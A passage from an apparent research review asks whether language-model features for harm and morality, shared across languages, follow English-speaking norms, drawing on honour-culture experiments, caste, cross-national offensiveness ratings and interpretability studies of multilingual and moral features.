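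The three-way distinction extends an older contrast between East and West. According to Cross and Uskul's summary in *The Pursuit of Honor* (2022), East Asians tended to define themselves by their close relationships and groups, and people in Western societies by their own traits, beliefs and goals. That contrast has no obvious place for Iran, Pakistan, Spain or the American South, where researchers have found strong concerns about honour.

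In-Mind's *Honor and Emotion*, an article for general readers, describes a comparison of Pakistani and European-American participants who wrote about a real incident in which someone had devalued their family. Verbal insults were the most common in both groups, but the Pakistani participants reported more anger and shame about them. Both groups may thus recognise an insult to the family but differ in how much it matters to them.

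Shame also has a different role where honour is important. In-Mind compares showing shame to apologising, because it tells others that the person wants their forgiveness and good opinion. Shame can therefore help repair the damage. A model that had learned about shame mainly from English self-help books might represent it only as a kind of suffering.

These are ideal types, and people in any society hold a mixture of such ideals. *In the eyes of others* (Shafa, 2014) therefore studies honour and dignity ideals apart from any particular culture, and how they relate to bodily signs of threat and challenge after an insult.

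### Southern honour in the United States

White southerners in the United States speak English, but historians have long described a code of honour among them. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) traces it to settlers from the borderlands of Britain, many of whom kept herds. Thieves could easily drive off a herd, and the frontier had little law enforcement, so a man who let an insult pass risked looking like an easy target. The code had definite rules. According to an observer in 1934, juries in much of the South wouldn't convict a man of murder if the victim had insulted him and he had warned the victim to retract the insult or make up for it.

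Traces of these rules remain in more recent surveys and crime figures. White southern men were no more likely than other men to approve of violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of a man punching a drunken stranger who bumped into him and his wife. Homicide rates among white men were higher in the South for killings that arose from arguments, but not for those committed during robberies or burglaries. A single feature for violence would not capture this distinction.

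Cohen and colleagues then tested how southerners react to an insult, in three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan. They counted students who had lived in the South for at least six years as southerners. Each student walked down a narrow hallway. In the insult condition, an accomplice of the experimenters bumped him with a shoulder and called him an "asshole".

In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers in the hallway rated how each insulted student reacted. About 65% of the northerners looked more amused than angry, but only 15% of the southerners did. The students then completed a story in which Larry tries to kiss Steve's fiancée at a party. Among the insulted southerners, 75% had Steve injure Larry or threaten to, compared with 20% of the southerners in the control group. Among northerners, 41% of those insulted and 55% of the control group did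 so, which isn't a significant difference.

The second experiment used saliva samples from 173 students. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and by 42% in other southerners. It rose by 33% in insulted northerners and by 39% in other northerners. Testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and by 4% to 6% in the other three groups.

In the third experiment, with 148 students, another accomplice, 6 feet 3 inches tall, walked straight towards the student where there was room for only one to pass. Insulted southerners gave way when he was 37 inches away on average, and other southerners at 108 inches. The insult made little difference to when northerners gave way. Insulted southerners also thought that a witness to the insult would consider them less manly, although their opinion of their own manliness did not change. This is fairly direct evidence that the injury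 was to their reputation.

Other results were less favourable. Insulted southerners were no more hostile when they completed words, judged facial expressions or interpreted ambiguous situations, such as one driver cutting off another. They didn't volunteer for stronger electric shocks to prove their toughness. The presence of a witness to the insult generally made no difference, except in the question about manliness. This is surprising if reputation is what matters. The difference in anger and amusement was weak and inconsistent in the second and third experiments, perhaps because the students had to chew gum and keep quiet. Cohen and colleagues asked readers to treat this difference with caution until someone replicated it.

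The main tests compared insulted southerners with the other three groups combined, and the evidence was clear for the hallway encounter (p < 0.001) but weaker for both hormones (p < 0.03). The team also widened its definition of the South in the later experiments to find enough participants. All the students attended a northern university, and most came from well-off families. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this made the regional difference smaller than it would be in a representative sample, but the experiments can't confirm that.

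Politeness is also part of the honour code. Cohen (1998), in *Culture, Organization, and Violence*, notes that a southerner may behave more politely than a northerner when neither has been insulted. An apology that is a pleasantry in the North might therefore be a way to prevent a fight in the South.

Institutions help to maintain these norms. For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the United States letters from job applicants who said they had killed someone in a conflict over honour. Companies in the South and West were more likely than northern ones to reply with understanding. The researchers also sent newspapers the facts of a stabbing that followed an insult to the attacker's family. Southern institutions, including the press, tended to treat such violence more sympathetically. English text therefore contains more than one norm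 about insults, since two American newspapers can describe the same attack according to different norms, and a language model may train on both papers.

### Caste

Caste is a hereditary rank closely connected with Hinduism, but caste distinctions also exist among Muslims, Christians and Sikhs in South Asia. Dalits have the lowest status. Other castes long treated them as "untouchable", believing that their touch, or food they had handled, would pollute a person of higher rank.

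People infer caste from signs that mean little to outsiders. A surname or a family's traditional occupation, such as leatherwork or cleaning sewers, may reveal it. Diet may also reveal it, because many higher castes avoid meat. The signs vary by region, and some people drop or change their surnames to avoid being identified.

A landlord might ask a caller for her full name and whether her family cooks meat, then tell her that somebody has just taken the flat. The caller may be certain that he turned her away because of her caste, even though he used no slur or threat and each sentence would be unremarkable in London. A feature for slurs would not activate on this conversation, and a feature for discrimination would activate only if the model connected the surname and the question about meat with caste.

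India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 covers groups on official lists, which include most Dalits. The Act makes it a crime for someone outside these groups to insult a member deliberately, with intent to humiliate, "within public view". Whether a sentence falls under this provision depends on who says it, to whom and in front of whom, and a model given only the sentence doesn't have this information.

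English speakers often explain caste by comparing it with race. The Association for Psychological Science article says that theories of prejudice are useful, but that psychologists probably need to adapt or rebuild them for caste. It notes that caste, unlike race, is deeply rooted in religious philosophy. As with qeirat, it recommends starting with an open-ended description instead of a comparison. Of more than 33,000 articles in psychology journals between 1970 and 2019, only two explicitly addressed caste.

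A language model's shared feature for racism could respond to a well-known caste slur, because English texts explain the slur by comparing caste with race, but still miss the landlord's question about meat. The model would then recognise caste abuse only where it resembles what English speakers already call racism.

### Offensiveness ratings from 21 countries

The largest comparison discussed here concerns a more general judgement, whether a comment is offensive. For the *D3CODE* dataset, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The 4,554 comments were all in English and came from two collections that developers use to build toxicity filters. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

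The table lists the participants and shows how much they agreed with one another. An agreement score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The ratio is agreement within a region divided by agreement between that region and the others, so a value above 1 means people agreed more with people from their own region than with people from other regions.

| Region | Countries | Participants | Agreement within region | Ratio |
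|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab culture | Egypt, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 516 | 0.13 | 1.17 |
| Indian cultural sphere | India, Singapore | 554 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 549 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| North America | Canada, United States | 551 | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 517 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| Sinosphere | China, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam | 540 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
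| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghana, Nigeria | 530 | 0.14 | 1.36 |
| Western Europe | Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 552 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

Agreement was low everywhere, partly because the team deliberately chose many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. People from the Sinosphere agreed with one another no more than with outsiders, so the region may be too mixed to have a common standard.

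In their 2023 analysis of the same ratings, Davani and colleagues found significant differences in average rating between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, but the differences were small. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, against 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere. The spread of ratings within each of these regions was three to four times the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences but didn't remove them.

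Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. Two people from the same country could therefore easily differ more than the average ratings of two countries do. Some of the individual variation may only reflect how people use a rating scale, since a cautious person might avoid the top of the scale whatever they think of a comment. Even so, this evidence makes it hard to justify speaking of a single Brazilian or Egyptian boundary for offensiveness.

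Averages can also hide disagreements about particular comments. North America and Western Europe had similar averages, but most North American raters considered a comment complaining about transgender athletes offensive and most Western European raters did not. The two regions also split over a comment that listed abortion and same-sex marriage alongside theft as breaches of God's law. Most raters in Oceania agreed with the Western European majority on that comment, although English is the main language in both Oceania and North America. These were among the comments with the most disagreement, and a regional majority could be only two of three raters, so neither example is strong evidence about a whole region. Across the dataset, though, regions disagreed most about comments that mention a social group.

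Every participant also completed the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores people from 1 to 5 on each moral foundation. Davani and colleagues tested whether differences in moral values explain why ratings differ between regions. Only care and purity explained a significant part of the regional differences, and the estimated effects were small (0.034 for care and 0.007 for purity). Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments only 0.14 points more offensive. A country's average on care had no significant effect. Moral values help to explain who takes offence but leave most of the disagreement unexplained. The participants answered both sets of questions in one session, so the study can't show that their values caused their ratings.

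Similar moral values didn't guarantee similar ratings. In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. One of these groups had the highest internal agreement of any group in the study, at 0.18, but another had the lowest, at 0.07. Regions were more consistently distinct than these moral groups.

The language of a dataset is a poor guide to whose judgements it contains, and tools built on English text may not carry the norms of English-speaking countries. The 2023 analysis compared the regions' majority ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity filter. The filter agreed most with Latin America and the Arab countries and least with Oceania and the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues suggest that this may be because many of the people who label such data work in the Global South. The filter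 also gives fairly high scores in general, which would bring it closer to regions where people take offence more readily.

The ratings are limited evidence about local harm concepts. All participants said they read and wrote English well, which is unusual in countries such as Brazil or Vietnam. Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say they didn't understand a comment, at about 6%, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. This is odd for English comments, and some people in other regions may have rated comments they only partly understood. Davani and colleagues also acknowledge that English comments probably contain less abuse of groups that matter only in particular regions, and they didn't analyse caste. The Indian ratings therefore can't show how Indians judge caste humiliation, and participants in Cairo or Delhi weren't shown insults first written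 in Arabic or Hindi.

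## How features come to be shared across languages

Unlike the text that participants read in *D3CODE*, the training data of language models includes text first written in Arabic, Hindi or Persian, though usually much less of it than English. A model could store what it learns about insults from each language in separate features or in a single shared one. A shared feature might match what counts as an insult in English because most of the examples were in English.

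Languages come to share features partly because a model has a fixed number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and one feature for plural nouns needs fewer of them than a separate feature for every language. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) examined multilingual models during training and found evidence that features merge across languages. In certain layers, it became harder to tell which language the model was processing, and the proportion of neurons that languages shared rose markedly in the middle layers. However, the models tended to express a concept in English or Chinese, whatever language they had learned it from.

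### Early, middle and late layers

Early layers mostly deal with the form of words. In the Persian sentence about the insulted sister, they would have to assemble *qeiratash* ("his qeirat") from several tokens. Middle layers contain most of the features that respond to the same content in many languages, so a shared feature for insults would probably be active there. Late layers prepare the next word and so determine which language the model writes in.

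*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found that in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, features shared by at least nine of the fifteen languages studied were mainly in the early to middle layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle to late layers, like those specific to one language. A concept common to only a few societies, such as family honour, might therefore be easier to find later in the model than in the middle layer, which researchers often choose for their SAEs.

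### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

The most detailed evidence for shared features concerns grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a classifier to recognise the concept from the model's middle-layer activations. They then used an SAE to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier, and compared these features across languages.

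The lists overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in both models, so training on a more even mix of languages seems to have had little effect on it.

The team also switched off all the features that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, and the accuracy of the Llama classifiers fell to 61% on average, which is close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. In another experiment, they clamped a single feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change the intended property of the translation, for example from present to past tense, though not for every concept. It rarely changed other grammatical properties.

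The SAEs may make features look more widely shared across languages than they are, because they were trained on the Pile, which is mostly English. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the SAEs also reconstruct text in other languages well. Even so, they had less opportunity to learn features for grammatical categories that English lacks.

Brinkmann and colleagues think the shared concepts in a mainly English model are probably biased towards the way English handles them. They also warn that sharing may cause bias when two languages attach different social meanings to the same grammatical category. The same could happen with harm, a concept that consists mostly of social meaning.

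### Opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activate, and together they activate features for largeness. Other features track the language of the question and determine whether the model answers "large", *grand* or *da* (大). Of the 27 features in the shared part of the process, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in the researchers' simplified diagrams for all three.

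Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model still gave a synonym in the language of the question. This worked only when they made the synonym features about four times as active as usual.

The researchers also compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on French and Chinese translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. But Claude had written the translations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the features overlap between texts that French and Chinese authors write for their own readers.

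English was still the default output language. The shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on additional features specific to each language. This gives English words an advantage, but the concept of largeness itself could owe nothing in particular to English speakers.

### Models trained with less English, or none

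Because English is so prominent in most models, these studies can't show whether sharing depends on it. To address this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the rest was split equally among the other four languages. For each mixture, the team trained a 12-layer model on web pages and a 4-layer model on simple children's stories translated into all five languages. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English.

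A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but uses its features to predict what the model computes in the same layer and in later ones. Researchers can then trace how one feature leads to another and eventually to the model's answer. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of text in each language, which avoids the English bias of many SAEs.

To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted the short text sequences in each language *l* on which feature *f* was active at least once. Calling this count *A*, they computed each language's share and then the entropy, a measure of how evenly the activity is spread:

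$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

They rescaled the result so that 0 means the feature is active in only one language and 1 means it is equally active in all five. For each layer, they averaged the scores of its features, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

The score depends on which languages a feature is active in, but not on what the feature responds to in each. A feature that responded to killing in English and to spitting in Chinese could score as high as one that responded to killing in both. So could a feature that applied the boundaries of the English concept of harm in every language.

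In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B, which the team did not train, also had this pattern. In the 4-layer models, however, all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear.

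They also traced the features behind particular answers. The 12-layer models used shared features in their middle layers to complete lists of seasons or weekdays and to name the opposite of "men". But the models relied mostly on language-specific features to choose the preposition after "It was a piece" or *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup").

A model can lack a feature in one language because it was trained on too little text in that language. One model was trained on 90% English and only 2.5% Arabic. When asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", it answered incorrectly, and the group of features for men and women that was active in most of the other languages was absent. These features did appear in Arabic in the models trained on 50% English or less. When the team artificially added them to the 90% model, it answered correctly. Arabic speakers obviously distinguish men from women,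 but if a model failed in this way on a less familiar concept, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the language's speakers lack that concept.

Another cause was how the models split Arabic words into tokens. English "reading" becomes "read" and "ing", which both mean something, while Arabic *tafaqad* ("inspect") becomes *taf* and *qad*, which don't. The more a language's words were split, the more weakly they activated the features needed for the answer (a correlation of −0.82). This happened even though the team had trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of each language.

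Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between features specific to English and those specific to the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. These figures are hard to interpret because, by the published definition, a feature is specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if those sequences were split exactly in half between them, so such large overlaps must come from some other calculation.

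A more demanding test would compare models with no training language in common. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes to do this with Goldfish, a collection of models each trained on one of 350 languages. Zhou and Salhan would train a separate SAE for every layer of each model, run the models on translations of the same sentences, and pair up the features whose activity rises and falls on the same sentences. To rule out chance matches, they would repeat the comparison with the sentences shuffled. If features matched beyond chance, neither a shared vocabulary nor shared parameters could explain it. The paper is a three-page plan without results, and Zhou and Salhan mainly expect to find universal features for punctuation, numerals and similar elements, which would provide little evidence about morality.

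### The dispute over English as an internal pivot

Even if sharing doesn't require English, a model trained mostly on English might still process other languages through English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns a model's final activation into a probability for every possible next token and applies it to the activation at an earlier layer.

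In one prompt, the task was to translate French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent typically had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word was more probable from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that are closer to English words than to words in other languages, so that English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English, because most of the activation in the middle layers points in directions that hardly affect the next token, and the logit lens can't show what these directions represent.

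Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, go further and argue that models make their main decisions about meaning in a space shaped by English. They had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. It often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it rarely did for prepositions and articles.

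Schut and colleagues then tried to push the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a direction to their activations. Directions computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. The researchers argue that directions computed from any language should work equally well if the concepts were universal. Another explanation is that the direction is shared, but English sentences give a more accurate estimate of it because the model was trained on far more English.

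The two teams also used different tasks: Wendler and colleagues asked for a single correct word, whereas Schut and colleagues let the models write freely. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a concept in a universal form but use a more English form when it generates text.

Qian and Scherrer's experiments with copying activations between translations also separate the signal for English from the content. At the layer where the output first switched to English, an activation from the translation of an unrelated passage worked as well as one from the same passage, so the signal contained little or nothing about the passage itself.

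One layer later, the content began to matter. In a multiple-choice reading test, the team copied activations into Gemma from a successful run on the same question in another language. Accuracy was 22% when they copied the activation at layer 16 and 71% when they copied it at layer 17. With activations from a different question, it levelled off at about chance. The final choice between similar languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came much later. The order was the same in all three models, although the transition was more gradual in Llama:

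| Model | Total layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between similar languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Some of the English that the logit lens finds in middle layers may therefore reflect a default output language, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than an English version of the concept. This possibility makes the English words weaker evidence for an Anglophone norm, but it doesn't rule one out, because the content that arrives one layer later could also have the boundaries of the English concept.

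### The boundaries of a shared harm feature

The model trained without English still shares features across languages, so it isn't true in general that features are shared only because they are English. This is weaker evidence about models such as Llama-2, which were trained mostly on English text. Removing English text also doesn't remove every Anglophone norm. French and German web pages include translations from English, and French and German speakers may agree with English speakers about many kinds of harm.

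The bigger difficulty is the choice of test material. Plurals, weekdays and the opposite of "small" leave little room for moral disagreement. Seasons vary more, since the traditional Hindu calendar has six, but the five languages that Harrasse and colleagues studied all have a conventional list of four. The children's stories in the study were translations, so the Arabic and Chinese versions described the same events as the English ones. A model that shares features on such material can connect different words for the same thing, but *bu daode* and "immoral" may not refer to the same thing.

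Harrasse and colleagues tried one cultural prompt, "The best dish is…", on Llama-3.2-1B. The model named foods that suited the language of the prompt, and its middle layers were again the most multilingual, so shared features can lead to local answers. Similarly, a model might have one shared feature for immorality but give killing as an example in English and spitting in Chinese. Its answers alone would not show that the feature was shared. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about differences between English and Swahili answers, which could come from separate concepts or from one concept that the model expresses differently.

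A model's representations of questions may be less shared across languages when the answers depend on culture. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) compared academic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, with cultural questions, such as what the emergency number is. It tested a 48-layer Gemma model after applying several training methods that bring representations of different languages closer together. After this training, the representations merged in the middle layers for academic questions but stayed apart until later layers for cultural ones.

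One such training method raised accuracy on the academic questions by 1.9 points on average across six languages but lowered it on the cultural questions by 3.4, a loss Han and colleagues call "cultural erasure". Their cultural questions test knowledge of local facts and customs. If moral judgements behave similarly, more sharing could make a model worse at applying local boundaries, and the amount of sharing found for grammar would be a poor guide for concepts of harm.

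*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about whose boundaries a shared concept follows. The researchers trained 40 small models that were as alike as possible except in the languages they learned. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Persian and Chinese. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts lay on 50 scales, such as individual versus collective or red versus white. A wedding dress, for example, might lie nearer to red in a model that had also learned another language.

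Two models can represent the same concepts in differently oriented spaces, so the team first rotated one space to match the other as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words, then tested concepts outside that list. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from one another. The effect remained after matching the amount of English and using entirely different English documents, although the estimates for some languages were imprecise. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers. Different second languages could move the same English concept in opposite directions.

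So other languages can change English concepts in the layers where languages share most of their features, and the boundaries of a shared feature aren't necessarily set by English alone. But the study measured the positions of concepts, not judgements about harmful acts, and a shift in position doesn't show that a model has adopted the norms of the second language's speakers. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the second language half of the training steps, whereas only 0.13% of Llama-2's training text was Chinese. Chinese usage therefore probably had much less influence on what Llama-2's shared features respond to.

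## How harm and moral features are extracted, chosen and named

Mukherjee and colleagues measured concepts directly in their models' activations. In most studies of harm and moral features, researchers instead train or download an SAE, choose the features that seem relevant, and name them, often with the help of another language model. English can influence each of these steps, whatever languages the studied model has learned.

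### The SAE's training text

Most of an SAE's features represent things that are common in its training text. A chat model, for example, distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but such requests are more common in chatbot conversations than on web pages. Researchers trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, one with web text and the other with chatbot conversations. A single feature of the conversation SAE captured the distinction fairly well, and the web SAE needed more than 32 features to outperform that feature. The web SAE's closest single feature seemed to respond to mentions of harmful things, such as bombs, rather than to harmful requests.

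Both texts were mainly English, so the difference here came from the kind of text, not the language. For qeirat, both factors could combine, because a mainly English collection contains little Persian, and the Persian it does contain may be news and reference articles rather than family quarrels.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* isolates the effect of language better by using matched SAEs trained on either English or multilingual Wikipedia text. Besides translation, the study had models summarize English documents in Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. With Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual SAE preserved the content better than the English-only one.

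Even so, a multilingual SAE of this kind would probably miss many local harm concepts. Each of the two Wikipedia collections contained 2.1 billion tokens, but judging by the published settings, each SAE trained on only about 123 million, an average of about 6 million for each of the 21 languages. A word that Arabic writers use once in a million tokens would have occurred about six times. Wikipedia also contains few actual insults and threats, though it may define terms such as caste or honour killing.

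### Different features from the same text

Training an SAE twice on the same text doesn't produce the same features either. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features for part of Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

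The same problem appeared in several layers of three models, with two training datasets and several types of SAE. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with a penalty on feature activity, even when the same number of features were active. The paper concludes that an SAE usefully breaks up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

A feature for qeirat or for caste slurs might therefore appear in one SAE but not in another trained with a different seed. A comparison of English-only and multilingual SAEs needs several seeds of each, because with one seed of each, a feature might appear only in the multilingual SAE by chance.

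### Moral directions from English scenarios

Even a small SAE has thousands of features, so researchers need a rule for finding the moral ones. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) first computed a direction for each of the five original concerns of Moral Foundations Theory (they call purity "sanctity"). They then looked for features that point in the same direction.

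They started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of one-sentence scenarios in English. In one, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote more in the same style, and experts reviewed them. This gave 1,325 scenarios, with at least 216 for each of the five foundations and for a sixth category, social norm breaches that are not moral offences.

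The team ran every scenario through a model and recorded the activation at the last token. The direction for foundation *k* is the difference between two averages, scaled to length one:

$$\mathbf{v}_k = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{x}}_k - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{norms}}}{\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}_k - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{norms}}\|}$$

Here the first average covers the scenarios for that foundation and the second covers the breaches of social norms. The score of a new text with activation **x** is then

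$$s_k(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

A higher score means that the model represents the text more like the scenarios for that foundation.

The subtraction assumes that morality is distinct from convention. Many of Dranseika and colleagues' Chinese participants treated breaches of convention as moral matters. For people like them, the subtraction would remove part of what makes an act immoral.

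The instructions for writing new scenarios narrow the concept of harm further. For emotional harm, GPT-5-mini had to write about strangers and avoid family, close friends and people of different rank. It also had to avoid victims targeted for a protected attribute and conflicts between groups. These limits make sense if the aim is to separate care from loyalty and authority, but they exclude the insulted sister and her brother, and probably most caste humiliation.

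In a survey, 39 people, mainly doctoral students, rated the new scenarios about as wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). The ratings show that GPT-5-mini imitated the originals well, but not whether the originals cover what people elsewhere consider harmful.

### Scores on Reddit posts

To test the directions on ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues used them to score English Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. They kept only posts with a single label that the labellers were confident about. This makes the test cleaner but excludes posts that involve several foundations, as a post about qeirat probably would.

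The study covered 14 models: Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Qwen2.5 in three, Qwen3-30B and Mistral-7B, each in two versions. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow instructions and behave well.

For each foundation, the team compared the scores of labelled posts, *A*, with those of baseline posts, *B*:

$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1(A,B)}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

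The numerator is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution in the other. The denominator is the typical spread of scores within a group. A value of 0 means the two groups have identical scores.

All 35 pairings of a base model with a moral foundation showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71. The median was highest for authority, at 0.39, and lowest for loyalty, at 0.24. Yu and colleagues conclude that models acquire several distinct moral concerns by learning to predict text, and that later training modifies these concerns rather than creating them.

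The separation is real but weak. In the median base model, a labelled post scored higher than a baseline post about 61% of the time for authority and about 56% for loyalty, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are slightly inflated because the team chose the best layer for each combination using the same posts.

### Features that match a direction

Public SAEs existed for four of the models. In every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues compared each feature's direction **d**ᵢ with the moral direction by cosine similarity:

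$$r_{i,k} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_k\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The ten features with the highest similarity became that foundation's features in that layer.

The SAEs' training data added more English. Two SAEs were trained partly on the Pile, which is mainly English, and Llama Scope on SlimPajama, which is also mostly English. Qwen-Scope was trained on its developer's own data. All four are TopK variants, so a different training seed might have produced different lists of ten.

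The chosen features influence the weight a model gives to each moral foundation, at least on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, adding the combined direction of the ten features to a model's activation changed its answers more than adding the full moral direction did.

The procedure can only find features that resemble the directions it starts from. For example, an SAE could contain a good feature for qeirat that never reaches the top ten because no scenario describes a duty to protect a relative from insult. Anyone who reads only the lists would then think the SAE had not extracted it.

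### Llama and Qwen

Yu and colleagues describe Llama and Mistral as Western and Qwen as Chinese, and say the contrast helps them interpret cross-cultural patterns. Instruction tuning increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. The features most similar to the moral directions were in the middle layers of the Llama models, but in the early and late layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

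These differences provide very little evidence about Chinese and Western morality. The scenarios and posts were all in English, so the study compares how models from different companies represent English moral language. The model families also differ in their architecture, training data, tuning methods and SAEs. The paper cites an appendix for cross-cultural patterns, but the appendix reports how steering changes each model's answers about personal values and politics, and doesn't discuss culture.

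One result is evidence against a cultural explanation. The most closely matching features were those for fairness and loyalty in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but those for care and sanctity in the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to the pattern in the Qwen models. That pattern is hard to attribute to Qwen's Chinese origin if a model from Meta can acquire it through tuning. The two Llama versions had different SAEs, though, which might account for part of the change.

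Chinese scenarios would be more informative. If Chinese writers described acts they consider *bu daode*, such as spitting in the street, researchers could check whether Qwen represents these acts as more similar to killing and theft than Llama does.

### Six foundations in the OLMo models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) computed moral directions in another way and reached partly different conclusions. It examined three OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, using 40 pairs of English sentences for each of six foundations, the usual five plus liberty. Claude generated the sentences from handwritten examples. Each pair consisted of a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a classifier to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones and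 used its weights as the direction.

The six moral directions in OLMo-2 1B had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another. The similarity would be close to 1 if the model only detected that a text was about morality, and close to 0 if it represented six unrelated topics. The same method gave only 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment. The moral directions are thus mostly distinct but have something in common. This could be wrongness, perceived harm or just emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson did not test separately.

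Schein and Gray trace all moral judgement to harm, while others believe it has several foundations. Yu and colleagues regard their separate directions as support for the second view. But Schein and Gray would expect a common component, and separate directions don't rule out their theory, since a model could distinguish several kinds of perceived harm.

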